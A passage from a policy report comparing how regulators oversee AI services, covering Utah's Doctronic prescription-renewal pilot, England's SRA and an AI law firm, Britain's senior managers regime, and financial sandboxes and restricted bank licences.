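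The office has put off measuring most outcomes until later phases, once safety is better established. At three months, its evidence of benefit was anecdotal, such as praise for service in several languages and at any hour. Starting with safety is sensible, but it means the state will decide whether to let the AI send renewals by itself before it has much evidence of what happened to the patients.

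### When the software changes

The phase 1 results apply to the system that handled those cases, and Doctronic is already considering changes to it. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that physicians have called many escalations overcautious.

In the published figures, needless escalations made up about 9% of all requests. If the AI approved only those as well, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. In practice it would also begin to approve some of the other 19%, which physicians thought it was right to escalate. In its data sheet, as TechTarget quotes it, the state welcomed overcaution in a new system and said of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

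Doctronic's contract provides for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and for regularly updating its safety parameters. The AI office's director must approve in writing any amendment to the company's proposal, but the proposal does not name a model or a version. Doctronic could therefore probably replace the language model that questions patients without amending the proposal, but it would need written permission to add one more allergy tablet to the formulary. Replacing the model should face the stricter requirement because it could affect every decision, while an added tablet affects only the patients who take it.

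In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned that once a customer or regulator has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Mello sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, so the state has heard this warning. But the state's slides list checks for model drift, the gradual decline of a system's performance, under long-term ideas for regulation. The signed contract contains no rule for deciding when a changed system must be evaluated again.

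How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what changed. If Doctronic retrains only the software that reads pill bottles, it can test the new version on thousands of stored photographs, and what physicians learned about the AI's medical questions still holds. If it replaces the language model, most of the old evidence is in doubt. Suppose it replaces the model after 200 of the 250 cases, and no serious errors occur before or after the change. The new system has then handled only 50 cases without a serious error, which is consistent with a serious error rate of up to 5.8%.

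Replaying old cases can recover some of the loss. The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point, so engineers could run past cases through the new version and ask physicians to read only those where the decision changed. But a new model may ask different questions, and nobody knows how last year's patients would have answered them, so after a major change the company would still need full review of some new cases.

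The FDA has a more developed approach for AI medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result will be acceptable, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

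Utah could copy most of this into its contracts. A plan for Doctronic might let the company add questions to the medical history if the new version decided 3,000 stored cases at least as well as the old one. It might allow a new language model only if the next 250 patients went back to full review. Each change that made the AI approve more requests would need written permission.

The approach works best when engineers can describe a change in advance, so it suits a retrained label reader better than a new general-purpose model whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. Even for a general-purpose model, a plan would settle who must do what, and a small office would not have to assess each update from scratch.

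Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had left injectables off its formulary for safety reasons, and that it hopes to add some, including diabetes medicines, once the system has proved itself. Good results with tablets are weak evidence that the AI asks the right questions about injections. Under the amended counting rule, injectables would start in phase 1 if they formed a new group, which is sensible. The state's summary of the rule doesn't cover what happens when a new medicine joins a group that has already advanced.

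The state can also tighten terms during a pilot, and its May memorandum proposed limits that would not relax as the AI's scores improved. Patients on three of the blood thinners would get only 30 days' supply at first. They would see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year from then on. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician by day 60 and then every quarter. The timing of these visits depends on how long the patient has taken the medicine, so they would catch slow harm even if the AI and its reviewers agreed on every renewal. The office's published list of contract changes does not include them.

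### Reports and audits

Between stages, the state depends on what companies tell it. Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, the number that physicians reviewed, and separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials. Separate rates are useful because a combined figure could hide excessive approvals. The report also includes complaints, trends that the company's physicians have noticed, and anonymised excerpts from a random sample of cases that went well or badly.

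About three months after launch, the office had received two of these reports and found them in substantial compliance with the contract. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring, but harm may go unreported if nobody connects it to the service. The contract obliges Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but doesn't require it to contact patients afterwards. A man who goes to hospital with a bleeding ulcer may never think to tell Doctronic, even if the ibuprofen it renewed was the cause.

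The state wrote stricter rules for the newer pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's. These companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's power to prescribe alone and returns every case to full physician review. Doctronic's signed contract has no such deadline and no automatic return to physician review, although the office may require extra safeguards at any time.

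An automatic rule has an advantage over discretion because no official has to decide, on incomplete facts and under pressure from the company, whether one bad case justifies a pause. For the rule to work, the company must keep enough physicians on call. If Nolla handled 300 prescriptions a day and two physicians each spent three minutes per case, it would suddenly need 30 hours of physicians' time daily, and patients would have to wait if that time wasn't available.

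Utah law also requires the office to audit companies regularly, and the office says it verifies key figures instead of accepting them. According to the June slides for the medical board, an independent evaluation of Doctronic had begun, and outside validation of its reported data was among the improvements to the pilot. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators on 5 October 2026, the same day it announced its new clinical pilots.

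The state's guidance and updates on the pilot contain no findings from the independent evaluation, so the published results still rest on the judgement of Doctronic's own physicians. An evaluator could help most by having outside clinicians decide a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the first physician decided. The sample should include renewals on which the AI and the physician agreed, since any mistake they shared would be among those cases.

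### Extending or ending the waiver

The last party signed Doctronic's contract on 24 October 2025, so its 12 months ran out in late October 2026. For an extension, the company had to ask at least 30 days before then, and the office had to decide before the term expired. The office's guidance, which already covers the October pilots, still gives the term as October 2025 to October 2026. It describes any continuation as the office's decision but records no such decision. The state's own account therefore leaves it unclear whether Doctronic's AI may still renew prescriptions in Utah.

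In making such decisions, the office may consider whether the company's participation has benefited the state's learning programme, how much more could be learned from an extension, and whether relevant legislation is on the way, under the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* as of January 2025. It may also consider any other relevant factor, which could include safety and benefits to patients, although the rule mentions neither.

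By these criteria, Doctronic had a fairly strong case. The pilot was meant to find out whether an AI can renew prescriptions by itself, but after five months no renewal had gone out without a physician's approval. Stopping in October would have left that question unanswered. Oddly, a slow pilot has a stronger case under these criteria than one that has finished its work, because there is more left to learn from the slow one.

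The slow start also matters because a company advances by treating enough patients, but its permission expires on a fixed date. Doctronic used more than two of its 12 months before the public launch, and moving to 250 prescriptions per medication group made phase 1 even longer. Nolla's pilot, which ends on 5 October 2027, needs only 600 patients to reach its final stage, so it may fit into a year more easily. A deadline is still useful because it makes officials decide openly whether to continue a pilot. Without a deadline, a pilot can continue just because nobody wants to stop it.

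The office can end an agreement at any time before the deadline. Under Utah Code, a company that breaks the law or the terms can face immediate removal and the usual penalties. The contract also allows a milder response to missed obligations, in which the office asks Doctronic for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement lapses.

This power is hard to improve on for protecting patients, because the state can use it without proving that anyone has been harmed. But it puts a lot of trust in the officials who hold it, since they would have to admit that a pilot they approved had gone wrong. In April, the two directors who had signed Doctronic's agreement turned down the medical board's request to suspend it. Their argument was reasonable, but an outside body with the power to order a temporary pause would have been easier to trust.

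A sudden end would also cause problems for patients. Doctronic's contract requires a final report within 30 days of the end date, but no plan for passing patients to another prescriber. Patients would have to find a doctor before their tablets ran out, which could take three months for someone who had just collected a 90-day supply but only a week for someone near the end of theirs. The patients most attracted to an AI renewal service are probably those who had no doctor to begin with.

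England has nothing quite like these stages. When Philip Young planned to move from reading all of Garfield's documents to reading a sample, the firm had no published pass mark to meet first. Its authorisation has no announced end date, so it can plan years ahead, unlike Doctronic. But the permission is harder to end, because the SRA would need grounds to revoke it and the firm could appeal, whereas Boyd can end a pilot by email.

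A pilot in Utah has to end even if it succeeds. The office cannot change the underlying rule and can only recommend a change to legislators in its annual report, due before 30 November. With both extensions the law now allows, Doctronic's permission could last until October 2028 at the latest, if the state amends the contract to match. If neither the legislature nor the licensing agency has changed the rule by then, the ban on AI renewals will apply to Doctronic again.

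## Named people who answer for the system

Ending a pilot protects future patients but doesn't help anyone the AI has already harmed. Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a blood thinner for a man with a bleeding ulcer, and he ends up in hospital. The state can discipline a clinician who acted unprofessionally, but the man gets no money from that. A court can order whoever was at fault to compensate him, but he may collect only if an insurer covers the claim or the company has enough money to pay.

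Professional discipline, civil liability and insurance can fall on different people. Regulators name an accountable person mostly to have someone to discipline, hoping that a person whose career is at stake will keep the system in order.

| | English AI law firm | Utah prescribing pilot | British bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Solicitors, managers and a compliance officer | The physician named as prescriber | The senior manager for that part of the business |
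| Discipline | The SRA can act against any of them | For Doctronic, the state has waived much of it for physicians who only lend their names | Regulators can fine or ban the manager |
| Claim for damages | Mainly against the firm | Against the company, and possibly the physician | Mainly against the bank |
| Source of the money | Compulsory insurance | Insurance or the company's own funds | The bank's own funds |

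### Solicitors, managers and compliance officers

In its warning notice of August 2026, the SRA told solicitors that they remain accountable for their work "regardless of how that work has been prepared". A solicitor must provide a competent service and put only properly arguable points to a court. A firm's managers are responsible for its compliance. If they share management, they are jointly and severally responsible, so the SRA can hold any one of them responsible for the whole. The firm's compliance officer for legal practice must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision.

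Much of the notice is written for cases where a lawyer used AI to prepare something, but Garfield may send a letter that no solicitor has read. A solicitor's duty to supervise covers "others providing legal services", which the SRA applies to junior and unqualified colleagues, and it is not obvious that this includes software. But the firm itself must run effective controls and give competent service whether or not a solicitor worked on the letter. The managers and the compliance officer therefore matter more in an AI law firm than in one where a solicitor handles each file.

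In the 2025 *Ayinde* case, which concerned invented citations, the High Court said that lawyers are personally responsible for the accuracy of their submissions, whatever tools they use. The solicitor and the barrister faced an application to make them pay the costs they had wasted, and the court referred both to their regulators. The SRA says that blaming the AI would be no defence and that putting false material before a court can amount to contempt.

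Lawyers have still kept making these mistakes. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, including false citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. Cox (2026), in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*, names Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell among the firms whose AI mistakes preceded the notice. Both are large firms with plenty of people to check a citation. Personal responsibility may have prevented many more cases, but the threat of discipline evidently does not make every lawyer check.

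### What a firm must be able to prove

The SRA's notice reminds solicitors of their existing duty to be able to justify their decisions and actions. It creates no new duties, but it warns that anyone who disregards it risks disciplinary action.

A firm must now show some fairly specific things. Before staff enter client information into an AI system, the firm should be satisfied that the data stays in a secure environment and that outsiders cannot see it. The supplier must not train its models on the data without proper authorisation, or keep it longer than necessary. For court documents, the lawyer should be sure that each cited case is genuine and relevant, supports the argument, and has a citation that others can verify. The SRA leaves firms to decide how to do this.

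In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), the law graduate Eleonora Dimitrova predicts that supervisors will ask why a firm chose its system, which risks it identified when buying it, and what it understood about where data would go. She considers checking outputs "not a primary control" and says it shows only that a firm reacts to problems.

She is probably right about the paperwork, since a regulator investigating a mistake will want to know whether anyone had considered the risk beforehand. But she goes too far on checking. The SRA's notice strongly emphasises verifying what goes to court, and a firm that submitted a fake citation would still be in trouble even if it had thorough procurement records.

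Garfield's hardest decision to justify may be when to stop reading every document. Philip Young planned to move to sampling without a published pass mark. If a bad claim then got through, the SRA could reasonably ask what error rate he had measured before the change, how he chose the sample and what he would have done if errors had risen. He could answer most of these questions with dated test results.

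### The physician on the prescription

Each prescription from a Utah pilot programme goes out under a physician's licence and National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a clinician in the American health system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". The office also says a physician may approve a refill directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI, which means a physician can count as having approved a prescription they never saw.

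Naming a clinician on Doctronic's prescription renewals provides much less accountability than it appears to. In Section 15(D) of Schedule A to Doctronic's contract, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce conduct rules against the named clinician if they rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and do not interact directly with a patient or another healthcare provider.

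The list of rules is long. It includes the state's general definitions of unlawful and unprofessional conduct. Under Utah Code's *Unlawful and Unprofessional Conduct*, unlawful conduct covers practising without a licence and impersonating another licensee. The contract also lists separate conduct rules for physicians, nurses, psychologists and others. (It cites the physicians' rules under title 59, which is Utah's tax code, although the link behind the citation leads to the right section of title 58.)

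Utah had a reason to offer some protection. Physicians who put their names on prescriptions for strangers would normally risk discipline, and few would agree to do it without protection. But the state could have limited the waiver to duties that these physicians cannot avoid breaching, such as dealing with the patient. Instead, it promised not to enforce whole sections of the conduct rules.

The promise protects physicians more in phase 3 of the pilot than in phase 1, because they review fewer of the renewals. In phase 1, if the reviewing physician is also the named prescriber, the Division could probably still discipline them for a reckless approval, since their role goes beyond being named. In phase 3, when physicians only sample the renewals, someone named on 20,000 a year might see 1,000 of them, and the promise would cover their role in most of the other 19,000.

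Under the condition about direct contact, if the named prescriber takes a call from a pharmacist who doubts a renewal, they have arguably interacted with another healthcare provider and lost the protection for that renewal. It is fair that someone who steps in should answer for what they do, but the condition might lead a cautious physician to leave such calls to a colleague.

The Division's promise to Doctronic over unlicensed practice lasts only as long as the company keeps to the contract. Section 15(D), which protects physicians, does not state this condition, so a physician probably stays protected if Doctronic breaks a term without the physician's knowledge, at least until the agreement ends.

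### What an injured patient can still do

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy preserves every legal remedy against the company for users, third parties and all state bodies except the Division. The man with the ulcer could sue Doctronic for negligence, and prosecutors and the state's consumer protection division could act if the facts justified it. Doctronic accepts in the contract that it is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, which should make it hard for the company to blame the physician.

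The Division's promise does not bind the man, so he could sue the named physician too. He would have to persuade a court that lending a name to the system was itself careless. The physician would reply that the state had approved the arrangement and that nobody was expected to read the file. It is hard to predict which argument would win. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis of the Doctronic pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* found unresolved questions about accountability.

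Suing the state would probably gain him little. Doctronic has agreed to hold the office and the Division harmless from claims arising from its work under the waiver, so the company should end up paying anyway. The contract gives the physicians no similar protection, so they depend on their own insurance or whatever they have negotiated with their employer.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a company must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, or insure itself, before it enrols a patient. But the contract Doctronic signed has no insurance clause. It requires "financial resources" in general terms and lets the office prescribe further safeguards. The office's summary of later changes to the contract does not mention insurance either. If the requirement applies to Doctronic, the state should publish the document that imposes it.

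A young company's promise to insure itself is weak. Suppose one software fault injured 200 patients and courts awarded each $100,000. The company would owe $20 million, the revenue from five million renewals at $4 each. An outside insurer could pay such claims up to the policy limit and would have its own reasons to ask about the software before setting a premium.

The office also says it now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Doctronic's terms had contained such a disclaimer, and by June the State of Utah listed updates "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot. The disclaimer was worth fixing even if no court would have upheld it, because a patient who reads that they cannot sue may never ask a lawyer.

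### Britain's senior managers

British finance has the most developed rules for making named people answer for an organisation. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that no one is accountable unless a particular individual is. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime then took effect for banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

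The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains the regime's rules. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Either the PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, must approve senior managers before they start. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for, and the firm keeps a map showing how all these responsibilities fit together. The firm certifies every year that less senior staff whose jobs carry significant risk are fit for their roles.

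The sanction behind these documents is the duty of responsibility. A regulator can punish a senior manager if it proves three things:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have been expected to take.

What counts as reasonable depends on the size and complexity of the firm, and on whether the manager arranged and monitored delegated work properly. A bank's chief operations officer, who is usually responsible for its technology, might lose their job if nobody had tested an AI system or if they had ignored three reports that it was going wrong, but would not lose it over one bad decision by the system.

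This standard suits AI services fairly well. Under Doctronic's contract, a physician either personally reviews a renewal or only provides a name, and the state has waived most discipline in the second case. A duty to take reasonable steps would fall between the two. The named physician would have to approve the protocol, look at the monthly samples and demand a pause if the results worsened, but would not have to read every renewal.

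This approach may be hard to apply as AI systems become more independent. In July 2026, the Mills Review examined AI in retail financial services. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), no respondent wanted to change the accountability model, but the review found it under strain where AI acts within set limits while people monitor it. It may be clear who is accountable, but that person will struggle to show that they had meaningful control, and therefore that they took reasonable steps. The review called for more guidance from the regulator. Phase 3 of Doctronic's pilot would also have AI acting within set limits while people monitor it.

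### Whether naming people changes what they do

The best-known evidence comes from the PRA's evaluation. In early 2020, the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take a survey, and 120 did. Among senior managers, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, as did 96% of the teams that run the regime inside firms. Of the managers, 83% reported an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% saw no change.

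The firms surveyed were telling their own regulator, the PRA, whether its rules worked, and the managers who replied were in charge of implementing those rules. The PRA itself advised some caution for the first of these reasons. Both problems are more worrying than the sample size, which Reid criticises in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* because it covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions in question. A sample of 120 firms is enough for a decent estimate if they are typical.

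An outside survey found a smaller effect. The Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the group surveyed changed over those years, and banks were also responding to other post-crisis reforms.

The more specific answers to the PRA's survey are easier to believe. Of the firms surveyed, 94% said handovers between managers had improved, and 79% said the board's responsibilities had become clearer. Managers who may have to defend their decisions later have a reason to want good notes from their predecessors. Half the firms also thought the industry had become more averse to risk, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about how much they had to document.

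The PRA found less evidence that firms were punishing people more. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents for which they cut a responsible person's bonus, but the data did not show that the regime had led to more of these cuts. Over about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 breaches of conduct rules by senior managers, although there were about 7,850 senior posts.

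Regulators have punished very few senior managers. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Financial Conduct Authority said that 47 investigations from 2016 to 2020 had led to one fine or public censure and one ban. A later reply covers 32 cases that it closed between January 2022 and late 2024. In two of them, it dropped the suspected breaches of the regime before closing the case. Of the other 30, two ended in a penalty or censure and 28 in no formal action.

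That is a low rate even for the FCA. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026) shows that the FCA took action in 42% of the cases it closed in 2024/25 and 56% the following year, compared with 7% of those 30 senior manager cases. The periods and cases differ, but the gap is large. Investigations are also slow. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported that the FCA had closed only 35 of the 68 opened since 2017.

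A low count could mean that managers behave well because they fear the rules, or that regulators find it hard to prove a failure to take reasonable steps. Managers may also fear a years-long investigation, even if it rarely ends in a fine. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes regulators as increasingly willing to act against managers who hide information. In that case, the FCA objected that Fuenmayor had not disclosed an action that froze accounts, even though his head of compliance had told him to. The case concerns what a manager personally concealed, so it gives little guidance to someone who supervised a system badly.

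The government is now making the regime lighter. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) aimed to reduce the burden without weakening the regime's overall effect. A bill introduced in May 2026 would let regulators accept a notification for some senior posts instead of approving each person first. According to Simmons & Simmons, it would also remove the certification rules and the requirement for statements of responsibilities from statute and let the regulators decide what to keep. The changes the firm lists do not include the duty to take reasonable steps, which is the part of the regime most useful for AI services.

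### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators heavily blamed the operators, who were the last people to touch the controls. But other people had designed the control panel, and one of its lights had led the operators to think that an open valve was shut.

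A physician who reviews renewals for Doctronic could end up in a similar position. The company chooses the AI model, writes the questions and decides how many requests the physician sees in an hour. The experiments on automation bias showed that reviewers under these conditions miss many errors. If a patient dies, the physician's name is on the prescription, and newspapers will find the physician's role much easier to explain than the software's.

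On this view, section 15(D) is partly defensible, because the state declines to punish people for decisions they did not make. But Utah cannot then use the same names to reassure the public, because if the named physician has no real control, the term "accountable practitioner" mainly identifies the person whose number is on the form.

Defenders of personal responsibility reply that it gives people a reason to demand control. A physician who might lose a licence can refuse to be named until the company lets them see the error reports, change the protocol and stop the system. The better handovers and clearer responsibilities reported in the PRA's survey give this some support, since nervous managers would ask for both. Personal responsibility also helps outsiders, because the named person can press for safety from inside the firm, which a regulator may visit only occasionally.

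The reply depends on whether the person can risk saying no. A bank's finance director has lawyers, savings and other job offers. A physician reviewing renewals part-time for a start-up has less power, and the company can look for somebody less strict. The reply also depends on a realistic chance of punishment, which section 15(D) largely removes for physicians who only lend their names. They may still fear a lawsuit, but that gives them less reason to study the protocol if an insurer would pay.

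Garfield largely avoids the problem for now, because Young, who would answer to the SRA, helped design the product and can change the software. If the firm grows and hires junior solicitors to take responsibility for its documents, they could be blamed for system errors they have little power to prevent.

Doctronic's contract has no equivalent of Young. Matt Pavelle signed it as chief executive, but the contract gives him no personal duty to take reasonable steps, and he does not need a medical licence that the state could revoke. Utah could add such a duty to its agreements for whichever executive approves changes to the AI, and punish a breach with a fine or a ban from future pilots. That executive can delay a release or hire another reviewer, which most of the physicians named on the prescriptions cannot do.

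## What financial sandboxes and restricted bank licences showed

Financial regulators gave new firms narrow licences years before anyone authorised an AI law firm. The closest precedent is a bank licence that is restricted at first. Investors are reluctant to pay for a new bank's systems and staff until it has a licence, and regulators are reluctant to license a bank that has neither. Britain and Australia both tried to solve this by granting the licence early and limiting what the bank could do.

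### Britain's mobilisation stage

A new British bank can begin in a stage called mobilisation, which lasts up to 12 months. During this stage, the Bank of England limits the bank to £50,000 in total deposits. Britain's deposit guarantee covers more than that for a single customer, so depositors should get all their money back if the bank fails.

On entry, the bank needs a complete business plan, enough capital for this stage, and at least a chair, a chief executive and one other executive. It can finish its computer systems, outsourcing contracts and written policies during the year. Regulators list the remaining work in the authorisation letter, read the bank's board papers every month and ask for evidence that each item is complete. The bank must apply to have the cap removed at least three months before the year ends. If it cannot finish in time, it may lose its licence.

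Mobilisation mainly tests whether the bank's managers can finish what they planned. The Bank of England says that new banks often underestimate how long this takes, especially building and testing IT, and it treats their ability to keep to the plan as a sign of readiness, which seems fair. But a bank with £50,000 in deposits learns almost nothing about whether it can earn enough to pay its savers. If it pays 2% interest and lends none of the money, it loses £1,000 a year, whereas with £400 million in deposits it would lose £8 million.

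The cap also leaves a bank free to take risks with its investors' money. MoneyAge's *Recognise Bank confirms removal of deposit restrictions by PRA* reports that Recognise started making unregulated commercial loans at the end of 2020, before regulators lifted its deposit restrictions, and had raised £54 million by the time they did. This is a sensible approach, because the bank could practise lending while its shareholders bore any losses.

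### Xinja and Volt

Australia introduced its restricted licence for deposit-takers in 2018. Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA establishes new restricted ADI licensing framework* explains that a firm could conduct limited business for two years, and then had to obtain a full licence or leave banking. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, hoped that easier entry would increase competition.

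Volt was the first company to receive a restricted licence, in May 2018, and Xinja received one that December. Both had full licences by the end of 2019, well within the two years, but neither survived as a bank. FST notes that Xinja quickly attracted savers but had no product that earned income. It could not raise enough capital to continue, and in December 2020 it announced that it would return its customers' deposits and give up its licence. In mid-2022, Volt also failed to raise enough money and returned its deposits.

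The failures were fairly orderly, because savers got their money back and investors took the losses. But the restricted stage had not exposed either bank's weakness. Xinja could not go on paying interest without earning any, but this hardly mattered while its deposits were tiny. APRA could have asked to see a working loan business before it granted the full licence, though its rules did not require one.

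APRA began a review in August 2020, before Xinja failed. The review found that APRA's approach needed to focus more on whether new banks could last and less on the short-term ambition of getting a licence (APRA, 2021). Under the final rules of August 2021, a restricted bank must complete a limited launch of both a deposit product and an income-earning product before it can get a full licence, as Finextra's *Australia to impose tighter restrictions on new challenger banks* reports. It also needs a more advanced plan for closing down, and must consider how it would return deposits. APRA's chair, Wayne Byres, said the aim was not to make licences harder to obtain, although APRA itself announced "stronger requirements" for getting one.

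The new rule would probably have helped with Xinja, because regulators would have seen whether it could sell loans at all. It would have helped less with Volt, because a small launch cannot show whether investors will still fund a bank's losses three years later.

Australia's deadline for restricted licences also caused trouble. FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank's licence as restricted ADI* reports that APRA gave more time to IN1Bank, then the only firm with a restricted licence, because the pandemic and APRA's own change of approach were beyond the firm's control. Utah created a similar problem when it lengthened the first phase of Doctronic's pilot without changing the end date.

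### The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox

The FCA opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016, and says that more than 95 other regulators have since copied it. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the first year. Applicants had to provide or support a financial service in the UK, and their product had to be genuinely new and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. They also had to need the sandbox and be ready to test.

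Most start-ups admitted to the sandbox received a restricted authorisation, which limited them to the volumes in their testing plans. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists other tools, including waivers of FCA rules and letters promising no disciplinary action. The FCA cannot waive national or international law. A letter applies only during the test and does not reduce the firm's liability to consumers, much like the promise Utah's licensing division made to Doctronic.

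According to the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, retail customers should not bear the risks of a test. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms, and have access to a compensation scheme if the firm fails. Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with minimal harm to customers.

FCA staff added safeguards to suit each product. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital in case too many homes failed to sell. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. These safeguards work well because the possible loss is a sum of money that someone can set aside beforehand.

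The tests of automated financial advice were closer to tests of today's AI services. In most, a qualified adviser checked the algorithm's recommendations. In one, an experienced adviser sat with the customer and could correct the advice before the customer received it. The firm could then use the corrections to improve the algorithm. In another, the customer received the automated report at once, with an instruction not to act on it until a second message confirmed it was suitable.

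The first design enforces approval, while the second relies on customers to wait for it. Some people who have just read that they should move their savings will probably move them without waiting. The second design's advantage is that it tests the whole automated process. A prescribing service could not safely copy it by giving patients their tablets and asking them to wait for approval before taking any.

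| Permission | Main limit | Usual length | Needed to remove the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mobilisation | £50,000 of deposits in total | Up to 12 months | Finished systems, staff and policies |
| Australian restricted licence | A limited range of banking business | Two years | Readiness for the full banking rules and, since 2021, a limited launch of a deposit product and an income-earning one |
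| FCA sandbox authorisation | The volumes in the testing plan | About six months | A successful test and an application to vary the permission |

In the first two rounds of the FCA's sandbox, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Of those, 41 had tested or were still testing when the FCA reported, and nine could not test, in some cases because they had failed to secure a partner. Three quarters of the firms accepted in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. Most firms with a restricted authorisation later got a full one, but the FCA did not say how many. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted its product.

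These results look good, but the FCA had chosen the firms carefully, and some kinds of business never got as far as a test. A sandbox could do little for a business whose main obstacle was money or another company's refusal. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the capital requirements even for a small trial, and had to consider selling policies for an established insurer instead. Some firms could not test as planned because banks would not give them an account.

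Admission has since become harder. The FCA accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%) between the launch and the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 applications and accepted 14, although some of the others may still have been awaiting a decision (FCA, 2026, reply to a freedom of information request). Accepted firms do not always test their product. Only 44% of the accepted firms that served wholesale markets had done so by the end of 2023, and only 25% of those that wanted to issue investment funds as digital tokens.

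### What happened to sandbox firms' funding

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known evaluation of the sandbox, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. For example, a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given quarter would then have a 15% chance. The firms also became more likely to survive and to file patents.

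The researchers compared sandbox firms with similar firms that had not entered. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive rounds, they also compared early entrants with later ones.

The second comparison is important because FCA staff look for a convincing product with a clear benefit when they admit firms. Investors look for much the same things, so accepted firms might have raised more money even without the sandbox. Researchers can match firms on age and size, but it is much harder to match them on how good their founders are. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes part of this problem, since the FCA eventually accepted both.

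The study cannot remove all selection bias, because firms partly choose when to apply. A firm has to be ready to test when it enters the sandbox, and a firm about to launch a product is likely to be looking for money. Entry also usually came with a restricted authorisation, and according to the FCA's own report, investors can be reluctant to work with financial technology firms that are not yet authorised. The study may therefore have measured the value of getting a licence sooner as well as the value of a supervised test.

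The sandbox may also have helped firms outside it. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found positive effects on the wider British fintech industry. If competitors learned from the tests or investors became more interested in the field, comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox would understate its benefits.

Cornelli and colleagues did not measure what happened to customers. More investment can mean that a firm has a better product, but a lender can also attract investors because its borrowers pay more than they realise. The FCA came closer in its 2017 report, where it said that every test kept to the standard safeguards, but it gave no figures for complaints or customers' losses. A regulator deciding whether to license an AI doctor would find those figures more useful than data on fundraising.

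### Objections to the sandbox

Some critics worry that a regulator who helps a firm design its test will find it hard to judge the result. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The FCA gives each sandbox firm its own case officer and counts investment and product launches among its indicators of success. In the FCA's *Innovation Insights* (April 2026), a chief executive says working with the FCA "felt like a partnership", although his firm had used the FCA's advice service rather than the sandbox.

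The FCA turns away most applicants to its sandbox. A panel of senior staff decides who gets in, and a firm must apply separately before it can trade without restrictions. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports a survey by Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance, in which a majority of participants found authorisation daunting.

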